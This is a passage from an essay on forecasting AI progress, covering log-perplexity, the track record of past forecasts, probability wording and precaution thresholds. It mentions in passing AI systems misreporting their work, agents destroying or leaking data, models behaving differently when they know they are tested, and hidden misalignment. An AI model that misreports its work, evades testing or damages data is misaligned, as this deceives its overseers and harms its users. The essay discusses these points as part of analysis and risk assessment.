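Another weakness of log-perplexity is that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its score on this measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that log-perplexity is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his comparison of OpenAI's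 models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. Someone predicting from log-perplexity would have wrongly picked GPT-4.5 as the most capable of the four.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even for simple predictions, a better score doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine of them and 40% on the other. It gets nine right, with a log-perplexity of 0.55. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on eight questions and 30% on two. It gets only eight right but has a log-perplexity of 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better.

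Many research teams have found log-perplexity a good guide to whether pretraining is working, and it has fallen as AI has become more capable. But as Mowshowitz notes in his discussion of the essay, nearly everything about AI improves over time, so two quantities that improve together need not be closely linked.

### Checking the link

A forecaster can start by listing the hardest parts of the milestone and asking whether the measure would show that AI still couldn't do them. Time horizon does poorly on this test because METR's standard tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, while a software engineer also has to decide what is worth building. Coding uplift does better because engineers lose time when an AI misreports what it has done, which lowers the uplift. Halstead worries, though, that honesty and judgment may improve more slowly than technical skill. They would then hold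 back a growing share of the work, and the uplift trend would slow before it reached 20.

The link should also have a record of correct predictions. Someone who thinks log-perplexity determines what AI can do could write down now what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, such as design a training method that its developers adopt unchanged. Comparing models from different companies would be another test. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. If log-perplexity largely determines ability, the two models should become about equally capable after similar further training. If one turns out much better, a forecaster should give less weight to any milestone tied to a particular log-perplexity.

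Finally, a forecaster can look for a different measure that leads to the same date, but agreement is weak evidence when nobody can check how either measure relates to the milestone. In 2021, Karnofsky noted that his median of about 2060 matched a survey of 352 AI researchers. Cotra's calculation gave a similar date. A survey of opinions and a calculation about brains have little in common, so their rough agreement must have been reassuring, but five years later both dates looked decades too late.

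## What past AI forecasts show about each kind of support

People have been predicting dates for AI milestones since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to ask which kinds of support have led to accurate forecasts. The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

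Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will be (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it passes and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it fails. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would raise that to 0.25, so she expects a better score if she reports what she believes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a rescaled version, the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

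### Simon, Minsky and the 95 predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were wrong by decades. Neither gave a probability, but if we treat Simon's prediction as certain, his Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

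Simon had evidence, since he had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, but he had no tested link between that program and the milestone. He assumed that methods which worked on small, well-defined puzzles would work on everything else. He was too early even about chess, a well-defined game. In 1958 he and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

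In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but Simon's and Minsky's forecasts fit the pattern.

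An earlier study is better known but less reliable. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They sorted them by how each person had reached the date, such as from a causal model, a philosophical argument or an expert's authority. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts', and people still quote this as proof that experts know nothing about AI timelines.

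The comparison between expert and non-expert predictions came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data had no column for expertise, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those marked "expert authority", which meant that an expert had given a date without reasons or someone else had relied on experts. The 33 "non-expert" predictions included some by experts who had used models or arguments. Both groups included predictions by I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil.

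Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show which group was right, because many of the dates were still in the future and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The experts still disagree with one another after the correction. If one expert says 15 years and another says 80, at least one is badly wrong, so a single expert's date is weak evidence.

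### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of 2022 produced much better data, because participants gave probabilities for events with deadlines. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

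| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which result in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

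The experts gave each of these outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent, and all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If that one fact explains them all, the right ratio is closer to the ratio for a single outcome, between 2 and 4.

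Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters were closer on both because they expected less change, a tendency that made their AI forecasts worse. This probably helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

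Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Extrapolation did well here, but these results somewhat overstate how well it works, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, and simple rules do well on both.

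### One year ahead

Some forecasters have since done well on AI benchmarks. At about the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest on what AI would achieve by the end of the year. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

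| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
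| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend and only remarked that the test looked hard. Others argued that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest dangerous abilities and attract scrutiny. That argument was plausible, but its assumption about how companies would behave was false.

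An out-of-date starting point accounts for part of the error on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the actual revenue.

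The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute regularly asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for forecasts, and compares these with those of superforecasters and the public. In late April and early May 2026, it asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was then 1.5 hours and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

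The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for eight-hour tasks. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes only 2.4 doublings, which would take until autumn 2027 even at the older pace of seven months each. So the median expert either expected the trend to slow sharply or wasn't using it. Superforecasters said 2028, so this time they expected faster progress than the experts did.

### Todd's review

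Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later checked his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that experts underestimated it less.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
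| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

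Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but he still missed by a wide margin. His forecast of six hours for the time horizon was on track. His guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

FrontierMath is in both tables. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, writing months later with more information, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for errors of this kind. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also had not appreciated that on a benchmark like this, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts percentage points would see the first step as a gain of two and expect a score of 10% to rise next to 12%. Both are mistakes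 in extending a trend, and Todd says he was more accurate after correcting them.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the group's December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

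In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2054 allows a 50% chance of an earlier date, so one early arrival doesn't refute it. But if the researchers had spread that 50% evenly over the thirty years, they would have given only about 3% to the period before September 2026. Their forecast had also moved about four years later, in the wrong direction, since VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey put the same achievement 27 years away, or around 2050. Meanwhile, the date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. In the 2024 answers, AI therefore surpasses humans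 at everything twelve years before it solves a famous maths problem, which is another sign of how much such answers depend on the wording of each question.

The sample may be part of the explanation. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. But LEAP, which chose its panel differently, didn't do much better. Its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

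He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insight. The worry was reasonable, but in this case the link between the measure and the milestone turned out to be tighter than he feared. Simon had made the opposite mistake. A forecaster who doubts such a link should therefore widen the range of dates on both sides instead of simply moving the date later.

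### Growth and jobs

Forecasts of small economic effects have held so far. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment. This is compatible with the surprising revenue figures, since $100 billion a year is about a third of one percent of the American economy.

Similar forecasts over longer periods cannot be checked yet. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about economic growth under different speeds of AI progress. Respondents expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth over five years if progress was moderate. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

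The sceptics deserve only a little credit for being right about the economy, because the no-change rule would have given the same forecast and many people who expect AGI soon also made it.

### Scoring a whole scenario

*AI 2027* is unusual because it made enough dated predictions for its authors to measure how fast events are following them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) estimated the pace of progress on each quantity, with 100% meaning that progress matched the scenario's pace. The overall pace was about 65%. For example, scores on SWE-Bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and its valuation was well behind.

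The figure depends on choices that the group explains. It averaged the predictions within each category first, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The pace for time horizons was 66% when measured against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and 104% against the corrected curve, which was less steep.

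By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 70–90%, it would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the speed-up from AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

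These are good results for a scenario that many people called absurd. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Gary Marcus calling it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". But the arithmetic depends on the rest of the scenario running at the same pace as the part already tested. The tested part is mostly about benchmarks, money and computing power, while the rest is about AI taking over its own development.

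### Which forecasts to count

Marcus, by contrast, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of people who fear AI doom have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus adds his own reasons from 2025 for rejecting timelines of two to three years. Language models failed at telling the time and following the rules of chess, they couldn't judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true, and nobody had a principled solution. He found it unbelievable that all these problems would be solved that soon.

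Every prediction of AGI by a date now past has indeed failed, because AGI doesn't exist. But the more serious near-term predictions weren't yet due when Marcus wrote. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open. Marcus's own 24-to-36-month period doesn't end until 2027 or 2028.

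Mock's stronger claim, that AI progress keeps failing to follow the imagined trajectory, is hard to reconcile with the results in mathematics, coding and revenue. Todd notes that in July 2025 former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

How accurate past AI forecasts look depends heavily on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the best-known public predictions. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. But predictions become famous partly by being extreme, so this sample is more overconfident than a random one would be.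 The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. The people who make these predictions also choose what to predict, so a high score could just mean that they chose easy questions.

A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on how late and unfinished predictions are counted. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The Ledger would count an event that came a year late as a miss. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard, rates 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only four are behind, and the other 22 are still emerging or can't yet be tested. Leaving out those 22 raises the success rate to 87%, while counting only the 14 confirmed predictions as successes, out of all 53, lowers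 it to 26%.

The tournament and LEAP are better guides than any of these lists, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and recorded every forecaster's probabilities. Those records show that most forecasters expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did, but not that the most extreme forecasters were right.

### From benchmarks to unprecedented events

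Extending a measured trend has been the best of the three grounds for forecasting benchmarks a year or two ahead. Forecasters who departed from the trend because a test looked hard were mostly less accurate as a result. Arguments from premises have been better at identifying what would drive progress than at predicting dates. Cotra's Biological Anchors, for instance, correctly treated computation as central but put transformative AI in the 2050s.

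There is little evidence that people who predict AI benchmarks correctly are also better at predicting superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests why. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, could agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean, so a correct benchmark forecast would support both of their views equally.

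Results from AI forecasters also suggest that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, they did significantly worse. Forecasts of superintelligence are usually conditional too, and they concern events that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They still reject probabilities of extinction from AI, but Narayanan advises LEAP and values it highly.

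The tournaments also provide fewer independent tests than they have questions. The current one has answers to 38 questions so far, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) had answers to 69 from an earlier set. But results on FrontierMath, coding tests, time horizons and revenue in 2025 and 2026 all came from a handful of companies improving similar models by similar methods. Forecasters therefore got most of these questions right or most of them wrong depending on whether they expected that improvement. If the improvement stalls in 2027, their records could reverse just as quickly.

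The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Another four years without AGI would therefore give little evidence about which group's forecast was better.

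## Setting the bar for belief, debate and action

People who make decisions about AI can't wait until forecasters agree, so they have to work with disputed probabilities. How high a probability needs to be depends on what it is meant to justify. A 20% chance that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 is too low to justify believing it will happen, but may be more than enough to justify preparing for it.

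### Believing what is probable enough

Many philosophers think a person may believe a claim once its probability is high enough. Richard Foley named this view the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. It naturally connects credences with ordinary talk about belief, but it leads to contradictions.

Suppose a forecaster sets her threshold for belief at 90%. She gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in each of the twelve years from 2027 to 2038, and a 4% chance of arriving later or never. She may then believe that it will arrive by the end of 2038, which has a probability of 96%. For each of the twelve years, she may also believe that it won't arrive in that year, which has a probability of 92%. If she combines these beliefs, she contradicts herself, because the milestone can't arrive by the end of 2038 without arriving in one of those years.

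Henry Kyburg described this problem in 1961, using a lottery. If there are 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A person with a threshold of 99% may believe that each ticket will lose, while also believing that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery produces the same contradiction.

Kyburg's solution was to reject the rule that someone who may believe A and may believe B may also believe "A and B". Other philosophers keep that rule and deny that a high probability is enough for belief. They point out that a ticket holder doesn't seem to know that her ticket has lost until she hears the result, however large the lottery.

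Kyburg's solution is more useful for forecasting, because doubts add up as Adams's theorem describes. Each of the forecaster's twelve beliefs about single years has only an 8% chance of being false, but there is a 96% chance that one of them is. She can safely say "I believe it won't arrive in 2027" as shorthand for her 92% probability. When she combines several such beliefs into a plan, she should go back to the probabilities.

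### Putting a probability into words

When people assert something, they invite others to rely on it, but those others can't see how probable the speaker thinks it is. Vague words make this worse. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a probability of about 65%. The colleagues who had agreed to the wording later told him they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

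Two organisations now publish scales that tie words to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments, and the office that oversees American intelligence agencies sets standards for analysts in its Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
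| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An intelligence analyst would call an outcome with a 60% probability "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Lifland and colleagues described a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as likely, which would mean at least 55% on the intelligence scale and at least 66% on the climate scale. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by putting the number next to the word.

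The IPCC also separates likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. Keynes made a similar distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. It is therefore sensible to write "a 50% chance, with low confidence" about AI in 2027, so that readers know the next finding could change the estimate a lot. But ICD 203 forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, readers can easily mistake "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" for a statement about how unlikely the attack is.

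AI companies have begun to rate their own risks in words like these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means goals or habits that an AI's developers didn't intend. The rating is based on four lines of evidence, each of which, according to Anthropic, supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself.

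The stronger rating is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the models have hidden misalignment, and each line alone would cut that probability to 25%. Together, four independent lines would cut it to 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the models behave the same way whether or not they know people are testing them, the probability might stay near 25%. On the IPCC scale, 1.2% is "very unlikely" and 25% is "unlikely".

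Changes in a verbal rating are just as hard to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". A reader who sees only those words can't tell whether the estimate went from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%, and the two changes might call for very different responses.

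### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that has a probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it pays L if the bad event occurs and nothing otherwise, so their expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents on its own network. It thinks there is a 2% chance that an agent will destroy or leak valuable data in the next year, at a cost of $50 million. Monitoring that would prevent this costs $500,000. The threshold for buying it is $500,000 divided by $50 million, or 1%. Since 2% is above that, the company should pay for the monitoring, even though it firmly expects that nothing will go wrong.

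Suppose a software company sees a 60% chance that AI will make its main product obsolete by the end of 2027, which would cost it $10 million in sales. It could prevent the loss by rebuilding the product now for $8 million, so the threshold for rebuilding is an 80% chance. At 60%, the expected loss is only $6 million, so the company is right not to rebuild yet, even though it expects the product to become obsolete.

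The company may also be able to wait. If it will know by the middle of 2027 what AI can do, and a hurried rebuild would then cost $9 million, the expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × $9 million, or $5.4 million. That is better than rebuilding now or doing nothing. Waiting wouldn't suit the first company, because its agents could destroy the data without warning.

If a precaution prevents, on average, only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(r × L). Monitoring that prevented only a quarter of the damage would be worth buying only if the probability of the loss were above 4%, so the first company's 2% would no longer justify it. The rule also treats each dollar lost as equally bad, however large the total loss. A firm that would go bankrupt from a $50 million loss could sensibly pay for the monitoring at a probability well below 1%.

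Two people who disagree about a probability may not need to settle it to agree on what to do. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both groups should support a precaution that is worth taking if the probability is above 0.1%, and neither should support one with a threshold of 5%. Their disagreement matters only for precautions with thresholds between 0.38% and 3%.

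With extinction, L can be so large that the threshold is almost zero and nearly any precaution seems justified. The decision then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can defend, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use such numbers. But a large L is also a reason to look for large losses that the precaution itself could cause. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in the question, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

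If a precaution makes one catastrophe less likely but another, equally bad one more likely, its ordinary drawbacks matter little compared with whether it removes more risk than it adds, even when both amounts are small. For example, a pause that cuts a 3% risk by a third removes one percentage point of risk. It is worthwhile if it adds half a point elsewhere, but not if it adds a point and a half. People who quote only the risk that a pause would reduce therefore haven't shown whether it is worthwhile.

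### Whether the costs of error should affect the evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't completely separate estimating a probability from acting on it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

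The cost-loss rule can express Rudner's idea. If wrongly approving the drug is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should approve it only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the buckles, a probability above 50% is enough.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists face the same kind of choice long before they state a conclusion. In her main example, pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many tumours the chemical dioxin had caused. Some slides were ambiguous. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

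An AI evaluator makes similar choices. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in a way its designers didn't intend. The evaluator can count this as a success, which makes the model look more dangerous, or discard the result, which makes it look safer.

One objection is that this lets values distort findings. An evaluator who fears AI could count every doubtful run as dangerous, one who works for the developer could count them all as safe, and both could cite Douglas in support. Douglas replies that the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a conclusion to be true is never a reason to accept it. This is a good principle, but outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an evaluator has followed it.

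Richard Jeffrey gave a different reply to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept, partly because the same finding can inform many decisions. Suppose an evaluator thinks that missing a dangerous ability is nine times as bad as a false alarm. By the same rule as for the drug, she announces that a model can replace software engineers once this is 10% probable. That threshold might suit a regulator, but a company that dismissed its engineers because of her announcement would be making a serious mistake.

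Jeffrey seems right about this final step. An evaluator who has a probability should publish it and separately recommend treating 10% as enough for a particular precaution. His advice works less well for the slides and the hacking task, because those choices come before anyone has a probability, and there may be hundreds of them. An evaluator can still set the rules for doubtful cases in advance and report how much the result changes under the opposite rules.

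### Who has to prove what

People in a debate often argue about the burden of proof, which is one side's duty to supply grounds or lose. Douglas Walton distinguished two meanings of the phrase. The burden of persuasion is set at the beginning and stays with one side throughout. The evidential burden moves back and forth as each side produces arguments that the other has to answer.

A debater who argues that AI will replace the best researchers by the end of 2027 has the burden of persuasion. If she cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, her opponent has to respond, perhaps by arguing that a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration. He has to support that claim because he is the one making it. If he can't, he has failed to answer her evidence, but that evidence may still not be enough to meet her burden.

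Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that people borrow the burden of proof from law too freely. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold and a rule about who loses when the evidence falls short. Many other discussions aim only to change how convinced people are, and nothing special happens when their credence passes 50% or 90%.

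In a debate about AI, a claim might be 85% likely while the rules require its supporter to show 90%. The supporter would lose, but it would be absurd for the audience to conclude that the claim is false. When two people have nothing to decide, they learn more by asking how much each argument changes their confidence than by arguing about who has the burden of proof. It also helps to distinguish the burden of proof from a low prior, which makes a claim hard to establish no matter who defends it.

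The burden of proof matters for governments because they have to decide. They could require AI developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers must. Or they could require anyone who wants to restrict a system to show that it is dangerous, which is roughly how most countries have treated software.

If a new system has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, a developer who has to show that the risk is below 1% can't release it, but a regulator who has to show that harm is more likely than not can't stop it. This can happen even when both sides have read the evidence correctly. The rule about the burden of proof decides every case in which the risk is between 1% and 50%, which may include most of the cases that people argue about.

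The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. They know how they trained the system and what it did in tests, and they profit from releasing it. Some harms would also be irreversible. The main argument against is that nobody can show that a general-purpose system is safe in every possible use, so a strict rule could effectively ban such systems or favor companies that can afford the paperwork. Putting the burden on those who would restrict AI protects people from losing something useful because of a speculative fear. But those seeking restrictions would have to prove a danger using data that the developer can keep secret.

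Walton's distinction suggests a compromise. The law could require developers to produce the evidence, while the government still has to persuade a court or a legislature before it restricts anything. The first parts of the law that Amodei proposes would make developers produce evidence by assessing the risks of their systems and submitting to testing and audits. His outline goes further and limits how fast companies may let AI improve itself, which would need its own justification.

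### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late for some measures to work.

The pace of change makes the dilemma worse, because evidence goes out of date while people are still collecting it. The report was meant to be annual, but its leaders issued an update nine months later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. A government that had spent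 those months designing rules for the weaker systems would have had to start again.

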